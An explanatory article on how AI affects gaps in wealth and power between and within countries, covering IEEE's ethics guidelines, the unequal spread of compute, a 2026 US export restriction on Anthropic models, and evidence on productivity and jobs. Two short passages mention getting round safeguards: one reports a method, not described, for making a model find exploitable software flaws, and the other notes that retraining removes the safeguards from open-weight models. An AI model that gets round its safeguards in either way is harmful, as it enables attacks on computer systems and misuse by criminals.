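# Artificial intelligence and the gaps in wealth and power between and within nations

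## What did the IEEE document say about AI and poorer countries?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people normally need intelligence for, such as understanding language, recognising images or making decisions. Like earlier technologies, it could narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Poorer countries sometimes skip a stage that richer ones went through, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building nationwide landline networks. They can also fall further behind when a technology requires money, skills and infrastructure they don't have. Within each country, AI could likewise narrow or widen the gap between people who own the technology or work well with it and people whose jobs it replaces.

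The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest technical professional organisation, with more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries in 2016, and it publishes many engineering standards. In April 2016 it launched the Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems with committees of volunteer experts. The programme's main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, first released on 13 December 2016. It warned, among many other concerns, that AI could widen differences in wealth and power between developed and developing nations, and within them.

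Version 1 was a draft. More than a hundred people worked on it, in eight committees that each wrote a chapter. The Initiative invited public comments until 6 March 2017 and promised to consider them for a second version. The chapters share a format: an "Issue", a short "Background", and then one or more "Candidate Recommendations". The members chose the word "candidate" because they did not want to present anything as final. IEEE cautioned that committee members might not have agreed on the text, and that the document was not a code of conduct, a policy statement, or an IEEE standard. It bound no one, including IEEE, and carries only the weight of a list of concerns that a group of specialists wanted others to discuss.

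### Three issues in four pages

The passages on poorer countries fill most of pages 85 to 88, at the end of the chapter on economic and humanitarian issues. The committee used the terms "developing" and sometimes "underdeveloped" nations without defining them. Here, "developing countries" means low- and middle-income countries, the grouping IEEE adopted in 2019.

The committee said that AI and autonomous technologies "are not equally available worldwide". It wanted AI's benefits to be distributed equitably, and it wanted training, education and opportunities in robotics and autonomous systems, particularly for the poorest nations. It recommended that governments, companies and non-governmental organisations work with bodies such as the United Nations (UN) and the Organization of American States to discuss how to educate and train people, and to encourage common global standards and open-source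 software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. The committee also wanted them to promote the distribution of the knowledge and wealth that autonomous systems generate, including through "formal financial mechanisms" such as taxation and donations.

The financial mechanisms are the most far-reaching idea in the four pages and one of the least worked out. A tax to pay for AI in other countries would need something to tax, an authority to collect the money and a rule for sharing it out, and the committee proposed none of these. Donations need none of them, but donors can choose not to give. By offering a tax and donations as alternatives, the committee left open whether rich countries and companies would owe poorer ones anything.

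The committee next addressed the membership of the Initiative itself, which came primarily from North America and Europe. It recommended that representatives from developing countries sit on every committee of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and that the Initiative foster conditions that would let people from those countries contribute. It also recommended educational initiatives for universities, industry and government, such as scholarships, exchange programmes and lecture series. It reasoned that many debates about AI take place in advanced countries, among people who live better than average, and that ignoring everyone else risked bias, classism and a general refusal to accept the technology. The target of representation on every committee is unusually firm for this document, because anyone can check it against the membership lists.

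The committee then warned that the advent of AI "can exacerbate the economic and power structure differences" between richer and poorer countries and within each country. The background consists only of three questions: how developing nations will implement AI with the resources they have, whether their economies allow for it, and how people without technical expertise can maintain the systems.

These are good questions, but they don't explain the warning. The committee didn't say how AI would make the differences grow, propose a way to measure whether they had grown, or name any company, government or institution as responsible. The questions are also all about whether developing countries can use AI, so they leave out the differences within countries, which the warning covers too.

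The recommendations under this issue are as broad as the warning. The committee wanted mechanisms to make power structures more transparent and to share the economic benefits and the knowledge justly. It also wanted more AI research and development in developing nations, and for their representatives to take part. It came closest to a causal argument in its reading list, which has eleven works from 2006 to 2014 on subjects that include higher education in Africa, "leapfrogging" (skipping a technological stage) and the automation of jobs. Leapfrogging is a way for poor countries to catch up, while automation may take away work they depend on, but the committee did not discuss which effect would be stronger. The only statistics on developing countries in these pages are under a separate issue, on personal data, where the committee cited a forecast by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body,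 that the share of people in the developing world using mobile internet would rise from 25 percent in 2013 to 45 percent by 2020.

### Access, adoption and influence

The 2016 draft conflates access, adoption and influence. *Access* means being able to get AI at all, which takes a connection, a device and an affordable price. *Adoption* means building AI into work, such as on a farm or in a hospital or ministry, which takes skills, money and upkeep. *Influence* means having a say in how people build and govern AI, including which problems developers work on, whose data they use and who writes the rules. The AI divide is the combined gap in all three.

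Open-source software mainly addresses poor access, while the committee's three questions are about adoption. Seats on committees and research in developing nations would bring influence. A country can gain one of these without the others. For example, free software does little for a hospital with nobody to maintain it, and a country with many enthusiastic users may still have no part in deciding which languages a system handles well.

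Poor access can also lead to weak influence, as the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition (2019), explains. Developers train AI on data, and people without an internet connection produce hardly any. The document cites an estimate that a single home automation product in the United States can generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lacked internet access, the average household generated none. Mobile phones fill part of the gap, but women in low- and middle-income countries were 14 percent less likely than men to own one, so phone data would underrepresent women. The comparison with home appliances is less relevant now that developers train the best-known AI systems largely on text, but a language in which few people have published online still provides little data for training.

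### A fuller explanation in 2019

The First Edition followed two drafts and more than five hundred pages of public comments. The Initiative now wrote "recommendations" instead of "candidate recommendations", and the material on poorer countries had grown into a chapter on sustainable development.

In this chapter, IEEE's committee wrote that AI risked accelerating inequality within and among nations if a few companies, mainly in high-income countries, controlled its development and marketing. The benefits would go largely to wealthier and better-educated people. Less-educated workers would lose out because machines would take over their tasks and no system of education or retraining would equip them to work alongside the machines. The chapter supplies much of what the 2016 warning lacked: it explains how AI could worsen inequality, identifies the type of company responsible, and covers inequality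 inside rich and poor countries alike.

The committee supported its point about jobs with World Bank estimates from 2016. These suggested that automation could in principle replace 85 percent of jobs in Ethiopia and 62 percent in Argentina, compared with an average of 57 percent in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The estimates don't account for how long employers take to adopt a technology. The committee noted that many poorer countries lack the electricity, communications and computing infrastructure that heavy automation needs. The countries with the largest share of jobs at risk may therefore be among the slowest to lose them, but the same lack of infrastructure also keeps them from benefiting from AI.

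It listed ten obstacles to innovation in developing countries, among them salaries too low to keep skilled people at home, missing infrastructure, oligopolies, and a lack of political will to give people access. Against these it set fourteen measures. Several are much more concrete than anything in the 2016 draft:

- help for developing countries in writing their own AI strategies and in keeping or bringing back their specialists
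- public datasets for researchers who cannot afford commercial ones
- AI research centres on every continent, with remote access to high-end technology
- online courses in local languages
- priority for AI infrastructure in international development aid

The recommendation on sharing wealth became vaguer, with "formal public policy and financial mechanisms" replacing the two examples from 2016, taxation and donations. The chapter also has no equivalent of the request for members from developing countries on every committee.

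The committee thought the upheaval AI would bring could be a historic chance to distribute power and wealth more fairly. It did not treat wider inequality as the likely outcome, and thought the result would depend on how people deployed the technology. To judge whether a use of AI benefits humanity, it relied on the UN's seventeen Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which range from ending poverty to reducing inequality within and among countries. Elizabeth Gibbons, who chaired the committee, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Our Shared Future* that the members could have spent all their time defining "benefit to humanity", and that they chose the goals because every country had had the chance to take part in drafting them. This choice brought the views of developing countries into the document indirectly, but did not put their engineers and officials on the committees.

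### Who sat on the committees

The Initiative tried to widen its membership. Many comments on version 1 called it "fairly 'Western'". In IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2, from December 2017, the organisers agreed that this description made sense, given where the first hundred members came from. By then the Initiative had more than 250 members, plus over 400 people in related working groups on technical standards. The organisers listed new members from China, Korea, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, and a background note from IEEE adds India. Members translated the summary of version 1 into several languages, and the Initiative added a committee on ethical traditions and commissioned a report on AI ethics in the newer members' regions.

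The change was real but limited for the countries the 2016 request was about. Japan, South Korea and Israel are rich, and neither list includes a country in Africa or in the World Bank's low-income group.

The figures for the First Edition are larger but less informative, because they aren't broken down by country or region. The governing board of IEEE's standards arm credited "more than a thousand experts", and Gibbons wrote of more than 2,000 participants in the Initiative. The board also said contributors to the two drafts came from six continents, but in 2016 the organisers had already claimed members from every continent but one, while admitting that most were North American or European.

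The IEEE First Edition lists twenty names on its sustainable development committee. Three have affiliations that clearly point to a developing country: a professor at a Brazilian federal university, a founder of the Ethiopian company iCog Labs and a research director at China's Bytedance. The committee on research and design methods has twelve names, with affiliations in North America, Europe and Hong Kong. Affiliations don't show nationality, and some of these people may well have grown up elsewhere. But on this evidence the Initiative had not put representatives from developing countries on every committee. The sustainable development committee, which wrote about those countries, came closest to including them.

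Gibbons stressed that the committees were open to anyone. But taking part meant doing unpaid work for an international body, which requires time, money and contacts, and fewer people in poor countries have all three. Who takes part affects what gets discussed. *Artificial Intelligence for a Fair, Just, and Equitable World* argues that the debate on AI ethics takes place mostly in high-income countries and that much of it has little relevance to the more than 700 million people in extreme poverty, while questions that matter greatly to marginalised people do not get the attention they deserve.

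Participation by governments has been similarly uneven. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, about three-fifths of the UN's 193 member states, took part in none. Most of the 118 were in what the advisory body called the Global South. The figure of seven partly reflects the choice of initiatives, since one was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and no other country could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is better evidence of the imbalance, because the sample also included larger gatherings such as the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The obstacle differs from the one at IEEE, since a government usually needs an invitation or a membership to join such an initiative, while an IEEE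 volunteer needed only to sign up.

The General Assembly required geographical balance on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI when it created the Panel in 2025. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so they must come from at least twenty countries, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. These rules give developing countries a surer place than IEEE's recommendation did, but the experts influence the scientific evidence that governments discuss and do not vote on laws or decide what AI companies build.

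## How unequally are AI chips, models and access shared?

Building and running AI takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to fit huge amounts of data, and can take months on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A country with only enough compute for inference can use AI but has little say in what AI is like. The compute divide is the unequal distribution of this hardware between countries, and between those who own it and those who rent it.

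### Three ways to count compute

Nobody keeps a full register of the world's AI chips, and cloud companies treat the number in each place as confidential. Researchers therefore count cloud regions, data centres or estimated chip capacity, and these three measures give very different estimates of how unequally chips are shared.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted cloud regions. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area whose computers customers can rent over the internet. In October 2023 the researchers went through the websites of six leading providers, three American and three Chinese. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips a customer could rent in each. They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

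- "Compute North": 17 countries, including the United States and China, with chips from 2020 or later that suit training
- "Compute South": 13 countries with only a 2017 chip, which may be too slow for training but is good enough for inference
- "Compute Desert": all other countries, which had no public cloud AI compute

Leaving aside the United States and China, India was the only country in the Compute North outside what the researchers called the Global North. The Compute Desert included some rich countries and, they wrote, all lower-middle-income and low-income ones. That is a slight overstatement, because the World Bank classed India as lower-middle-income at the time.

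The researchers also interviewed ten experts, some of whom suggested reasons for the pattern. Developers can usually train models on distant machines without losing much performance, so providers concentrated their best chips in the United States, where the first large group of AI developers was. Inference often has to happen nearer the user, because slow replies make a voice assistant annoying to use, and so older chips spread more widely.

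This method counts a region with a few old chips the same as one with thousands of new ones. By this count, China had more regions offering AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22. The study also left out Google's own chips and the clusters that companies keep for their own use. Later research at Oxford found AI data centres in 32 countries, about a sixth of the world's countries and barely more than the 30 in the Compute North and South.

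The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But data centres vary enormously in size, and many do no AI work. *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

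The most informative measure is chip capacity. Analysts convert each chip's speed into "H100-equivalents", named after the Nvidia chip that was the most powerful for training in 2023, and add up the results. Using a measure of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimated in its *Preliminary Report* that 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent in the rest of the world.

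Epoch AI reported almost the same shares for May 2025, so the two sets of figures probably aren't independent. Its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more. In October 2026 it published an estimate, based on customs records, of where chips went. By that estimate, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else.

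| Measure | United States | China | All other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 51% | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Capacity of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Compute by destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |

### Compute per head

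These shares look more unequal still when set against population. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, China 17.2 percent and all other countries 78.6 percent. Dividing a country's share of compute by its share of population shows how it compares with the world average, which is 1. With the Panel's figures, this gives:

- United States: 75 ÷ 4.2 = 17.9
- China: 15 ÷ 17.2 = 0.87
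- all other countries: 10 ÷ 78.6 = 0.127

The United States therefore has about 140 times as much compute per head as the countries outside the US and China, and about 20 times as much as China. The first ratio is fragile because it depends on those other countries' share of compute, which is small and uncertain. It falls to about 75 to one if that share is 18 percent, the customs-based estimate.

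The average for "all other countries" also hides how little the poorer ones have. In Epoch AI's May 2025 data, the European Union, Norway and Japan together had 8 percent of capacity. Excluding the United States and China, all remaining countries shared 3.5 percent, including Britain, Canada and South Korea as well as nearly all developing countries.

Compute per head also doesn't show who uses the chips. By the same calculation, Norway has about one and a half times as much compute per head as the United States, yet it is not a major developer of AI models. Companies can rent chips across borders, and Chinese companies do so on a large scale. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Counting chips by location assigns the remote ones to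 other countries and can easily miss the smuggled ones.

Compute is also shared unequally within the United States. Epoch AI calculated from data on chip purchases that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### How concentration becomes power

A company or government that controls something others need can refuse to supply it, raise its price or attach conditions. Three companies are especially hard to avoid. Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines needed to make them. Each has at least 80 percent of the world market for its step, according to the Panel.

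The US government has used this position against China by restricting exports of advanced chips. In the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, no cloud region in China offered the H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China has also tried to replace the missing chips with its own, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Few developing countries have an industry that could attempt to make such chips.

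Hosting part of the AI supply chain, or having domestic firms linked to it, is not enough to give a government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) lists Vietnam as the host of four positions in the chain, including the assembly and testing of chips, but links Vietnamese firms to only one. Switzerland hosts one position, while Swiss firms are linked to nine.

Concentration can also raise prices, since customers with few alternatives have to pay what suppliers ask, and a shortage makes this worse. By May 2026 chip factories could not keep up with demand, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists. The paper was about US policy, but a university in a poorer country would have to buy the same scarce chips with a smaller budget.

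The companies that build models also decide what data to train them on, what safeguards to add and who may use them. According to the Panel, US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and private firms made 91 percent of the total. China's share of models, about a third, is much larger than its share of compute, so the number of models a country produces depends on more than compute. Because private firms make most of the models, most people have little say in these decisions, even in the United States and China. The US and Chinese governments could in principle step in, but the Panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. It also warned that powerful firms might gain too much influence over their regulators.

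### The US restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreigners' access to an AI model almost immediately. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

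The Department of Commerce issued the order under export-control law. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make the model find software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic replied that the danger was minor. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, attackers could still get most of the same help from other models.

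The restrictions ended in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5, including for its partners abroad. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that the government kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

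The ban lasted eighteen days, affected Americans too and left older models running, so it probably did little lasting harm to most users. It was not aimed at developing countries, but it is good evidence that the US government can withdraw access quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The firm also pointed out that the order could reach products other companies had built on the models. A business abroad could therefore lose a service even if it had never dealt with Anthropic.

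Americans had ways to object that foreigners lacked. Six days after the order, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for its evidence, its legal basis and its criteria for restoring access (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legislators in Brazil or Kenya could also complain, but they had no oversight of the department.

### Renting compute and running open-weight models

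One reply is that countries don't need to own compute, because they can rent chips or pay to use a finished model, just as most buy their aircraft from abroad. Epoch AI notes about its own figures that a country with no large cluster can still develop AI this way. Renting avoids the cost of a data centre and its electricity supply, and the chips' owner bears the loss when they become obsolete. Renting is probably the sensible choice for most everyday uses in a poor country.

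Renting is risky because the owner can raise the price or end the service. Having the foreign provider open a data centre in the country helps only partly, because the provider must still obey its home country's laws. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a 2018 US law that lets US law enforcement agencies demand data from American companies wherever in the world they store it.

Open-weight models give countries more independence. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can download, run and adapt the models. According to the Panel, this lets countries keep sensitive data within their borders and prevents the developer from revoking access. A ministry running such a model on its own computers in June 2026 would have kept it even if the United States had issued a similar order against the developer.

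Some of these models are cheap enough for modest institutions to run. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100 chip, so a university could run it. The largest open-weight models need many chips for each copy, and a service for millions of people needs many copies.

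Those chips also need steady electricity. A planned cluster of 131,072 Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's data would need about 262 megawatts. At that rate, even 1,000 chips would draw 2 megawatts around the clock. Expensive chips pay for themselves only if they are busy most of the time, so in a country with frequent power cuts the owner has to buy generators or accept a much higher cost for each hour of useful work. Given the cost and the electricity needed, renting is often more practical than running a large model locally, though it leaves the country more dependent.

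Open-weight models are harder to keep safe. Users can remove the safeguards by retraining a model on a small amount of new data, and the developer cannot see or stop this. Criminals can do the same with a downloaded copy whether or not a government uses the model. The Panel considers the Global South, a group that largely overlaps with developing countries, especially vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage.

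Language is a problem for both rented and open-weight models. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. AI tends to work less well in low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text or speech for training. The Panel reports that models also produce unsafe answers more readily in these languages than in English. Safeguards may also fit local conditions badly. For instance, a filter designed around English-language bank fraud could miss a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

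Open-weight models have an advantage here because local developers can adapt them without asking permission. The Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. But adapting a model to a language takes data, skilled people and tests in that language, and without the tests nobody can tell whether the adapted model is safe.

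Even then, the country is adapting a model whose basic training someone else designed. It can keep the copy it has downloaded, but that copy will fall behind as newer models appear, and the country cannot make the developer publish those. To escape this dependence, a country would have to train competitive models itself, which is now so expensive that the Panel thinks it may take coalitions of countries.

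## Does AI widen income gaps between and within countries?

AI widens the income gap between two countries if it raises the richer one's income by a larger percentage. Most forecasts predict this. Measurements so far show that richer countries use AI much more than poorer ones, but there is little direct evidence of how it has affected national incomes, especially in poor countries.

### A formula for the gain

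The economist Daron Acemoglu pioneered a simple way to estimate how much AI raises productivity, meaning what an economy produces from its workers and capital. In simplified form:

productivity gain ≈ share of output from tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where people adopt it × average cost saving

Suppose, with invented figures, that tasks AI can do make up 40 percent of a rich country's output and 20 percent of a poor country's. The rich country uses AI for half of those tasks, and the poor country uses it for a fifth. AI cuts the cost of a task by 25 percent in both countries.

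- rich country: 40% × 50% × 25% = 5%
- poor country: 20% × 20% × 25% = 1%

The rich country gains five times as much as the poor one, although AI works equally well in both. If the poor country matched the rich one's adoption of AI, its gain would rise to 2.5 percent, and it would fall behind more slowly.

Even a fivefold difference in gains changes an existing income gap only modestly. If average incomes of $50,000 and $5,000 rose by 5 percent and 1 percent, to $52,500 and $5,050, the ratio between them would go from 10 to about 10.4. The gains are also one-off, and a 5 percent gain spread over a decade adds only about half a percentage point a year to growth.

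Acemoglu's own estimate for the United States is far lower, at 0.66 percent in total over ten years, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). A saving of 13 percent on 5 percent of output would give about that figure. Optimists expect about one percentage point every year. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to estimates of the share of US tasks that AI will make more productive, which range from 5 to 15 percent, and to the optimists' assumption that AI will keep improving.

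The formula covers only existing tasks that AI makes cheaper. It leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could make the gain much larger. It also leaves out the time and money businesses spend retraining staff and reorganising work, and assumes, in effect, that people whose tasks AI takes over find other productive work. Its most important limitation for income gaps is that it gives only a national total, so it doesn't show who receives the money or how AI in one country affects another country's exports.

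### Profits and the low-wage advantage

Businesses usually pay for the AI they use. If a Kenyan company saves $100 by using an American model and pays $40 for the service, only $60 of the gain stays in Kenya. Because so few firms control the chips and leading models, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects those firms to collect such payments even from businesses outside the AI industry.

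Falling prices limit this effect, at least for ordinary uses. According to the World Bank, the price of the same amount of output, at the quality of the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. Some developing countries also earn money from the AI boom. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods such as chips and electronics. But nearly all of that third comes from middle-income countries, and the most profitable work, such as chip design, is still concentrated in a few places.

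Automation could also make it harder for poor countries to grow richer by making goods for foreign customers at low wages, as many have done. If machines do most of the work, low wages save a manufacturer less, and it may prefer to build its factory near its customers. The World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020) describes research at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that found new technology could shift investment towards advanced economies, where automation is already established.

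That research predates ChatGPT and covers robots as well as AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, mostly does office work, so it threatens exports of services sooner than exports of goods. Call centres and similar businesses employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In South Asia, the World Bank found that generative AI had cut monthly job advertisements by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people. Across all the firms the Bank studied, the cut was 1.6 percent, and it was larger at firms with international ties.

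Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to jobs, and studies disagree on whether AI increases, reduces or does not affect the work rich countries outsource abroad. But even a small loss of these jobs could hurt the countries that do this work. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing contributed 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

### Who uses AI

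The World Bank used web traffic to estimate what share of internet users in each group of countries used ChatGPT in April 2025:

| Country group | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. The share of jobs with tasks that AI can do was only about three times as high in high-income countries, so differences in the kind of work people do explain only part of the gap. The estimate can count a person with several devices more than once, which inflates the figure for rich countries, and it misses most AI use in China, where other chatbots dominate. Only about one in four people in low-income countries was online in 2022, so the gap per inhabitant is wider than the gap per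 internet user.

Microsoft's figures for AI tools in general show that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South used AI in the second half of 2025, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). This gap is much smaller, partly because the Global South average combines the poorest countries with richer ones.

Businesses show a similar pattern. In a 2026 World Bank survey, about 20 percent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot, against 34 percent in the United States. For more advanced uses, such as AI agents that carry out tasks independently, the figures were 10 and 24 percent. The gap in chatbot use was narrower among small firms (17 percent against 24) than among firms with 20 or more workers (27 percent against 51). The survey covered only formal firms with at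 least five workers, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so it probably overstates how far AI has spread there.

The gap in AI adoption doesn't seem to be closing. The World Bank reports that adoption started lower in developing countries than in advanced economies and has so far grown more slowly. In the scenario it considers most likely, use in developing countries rises more than tenfold over the next decade, but the gap in percentage points still widens. Whether that counts as falling behind depends on the measure. If use rose from 2 to 20 percent in a hypothetical poor country and from 25 to 65 percent in a rich one, the gap would grow from 23 to 45 percentage points, but the ratio of the rich country's use to the poor country's would fall from about twelve to about three.

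### Forecasts and measurements

*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), models the world economy and finds that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Philippe Wingender, who helped build the model, attributes the difference to how much of a country's work AI can do, how prepared the country is, and how easily it can get the technology. On the IMF's preparedness index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, advanced economies average 0.68 and low-income countries 0.32. Better preparation and access would narrow the growth gap, but Cerutti and colleagues thought they were unlikely to close it.

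The World Bank reached a similar result by extending Acemoglu's method to 52 countries. It expects productivity gains more than twice as large in advanced economies as in "emerging market and developing economies", a group that includes China and India. This estimate assumes that the range of tasks AI can do and the rate of adoption both stay at current levels, so it would understate the gains in any country that caught up in using AI.

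The Bank also estimated AI's effect on potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. Without AI, it projects average potential growth in the 2020s of 1.2 percent a year in advanced economies and 4.1 percent in the emerging and developing group. With the largest AI gains, these rise to 3.6 and 4.9 percent. The poorer group would still grow faster, but its lead would fall from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. On these figures, the group would keep catching up, but more slowly, though some countries in it grow much more slowly than the average. The 3.6 percent figure is hard to take literally, since the decade was about two-thirds over when the Bank published it.

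A separate set of World Bank scenarios, from June 2026, is less useful for understanding inequality because it assumes similar productivity gains in rich and poor countries. The World Bank calls this assumption especially optimistic for the poorer ones. In the most favourable scenario, global growth in the 2030s is the fastest since the 1970s.

Measurements are scarcer than forecasts and come mostly from rich countries. A study of 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. A survey of 750 US finance chiefs implied a gain of 0.8 percentage points in finance and high-skill services in 2025. Researchers also found gains in China, and these were larger at big firms and at firms that were already more productive. These results support the forecasts that AI raises output, but they can't confirm the predicted gap between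 countries.

### Jobs, wages and profits within countries

When AI replaces a worker, the money that used to pay the wage goes partly to the software supplier and partly to the business owner. Since rich people own most businesses and shares, this tends to increase inequality. Early evidence from the European Union links a doubling of AI innovation in a region to a fall of less than one percentage point in workers' share of income, which averages 52 percent. Only models of the future show much larger shifts. In one scenario of full automation that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, output rises about tenfold while workers' share of income drops towards zero.

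The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll company ADP's records on millions of US workers. It compares "exposed" occupations, where AI can do many of the tasks, with less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. The researchers found no comparable gap among more experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy.

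The 19 percent is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had risen from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to 89. The gap was 16 percent in the November 2025 version of the study. In that version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employers had adjusted the number of jobs more than pay. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

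Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is the sharp change in interest rates, which affects hiring generally. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. The decline also remains when they exclude technology firms and control for shocks to individual employers. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but payroll records alone cannot rule out other changes that affected the same occupations.

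Danish studies found almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring, according to the Panel. The Danish and US results are compatible, because an average across all workers can hide a decline in one age group, and the US researchers found no general job loss either. The Panel also suggests that the effects depend on a country's institutions.

The US pattern's implications for inequality are not obvious. Exposed jobs tend to be well paid, so AI could narrow the gap between office workers and manual workers. It could also widen the gap between established professionals and young people trying to start a career.

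Developing countries have so far seen less disruption. A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies found that ChatGPT strongly reduced demand for roles it could replace in high-income countries. In other countries, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the advertisements represent developing countries poorly, and some countries differ from the average. In China, for example, researchers found losses concentrated in entry-level, high-wage and highly educated work, especially in larger and richer cities.

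New jobs are also unevenly spread. In the first half of 2025, the share of advertised jobs that required AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Within the developing countries the World Bank surveyed, exporters, well-managed firms and firms with a record of innovation were more likely to use AI. The gains may therefore go first to businesses and graduates who were already doing well.

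### The case for catching up

Optimists point out that AI supplies expertise that poor countries lack. A country with very few lawyers, accountants and agronomists could gain much more from a machine that can do some of their work than a rich country with plenty of them, because many of its people would otherwise have no expert to consult. A small shop can get help with its stock records or a letter to a foreign customer for little or no money, and a start-up can write software with fewer programmers.

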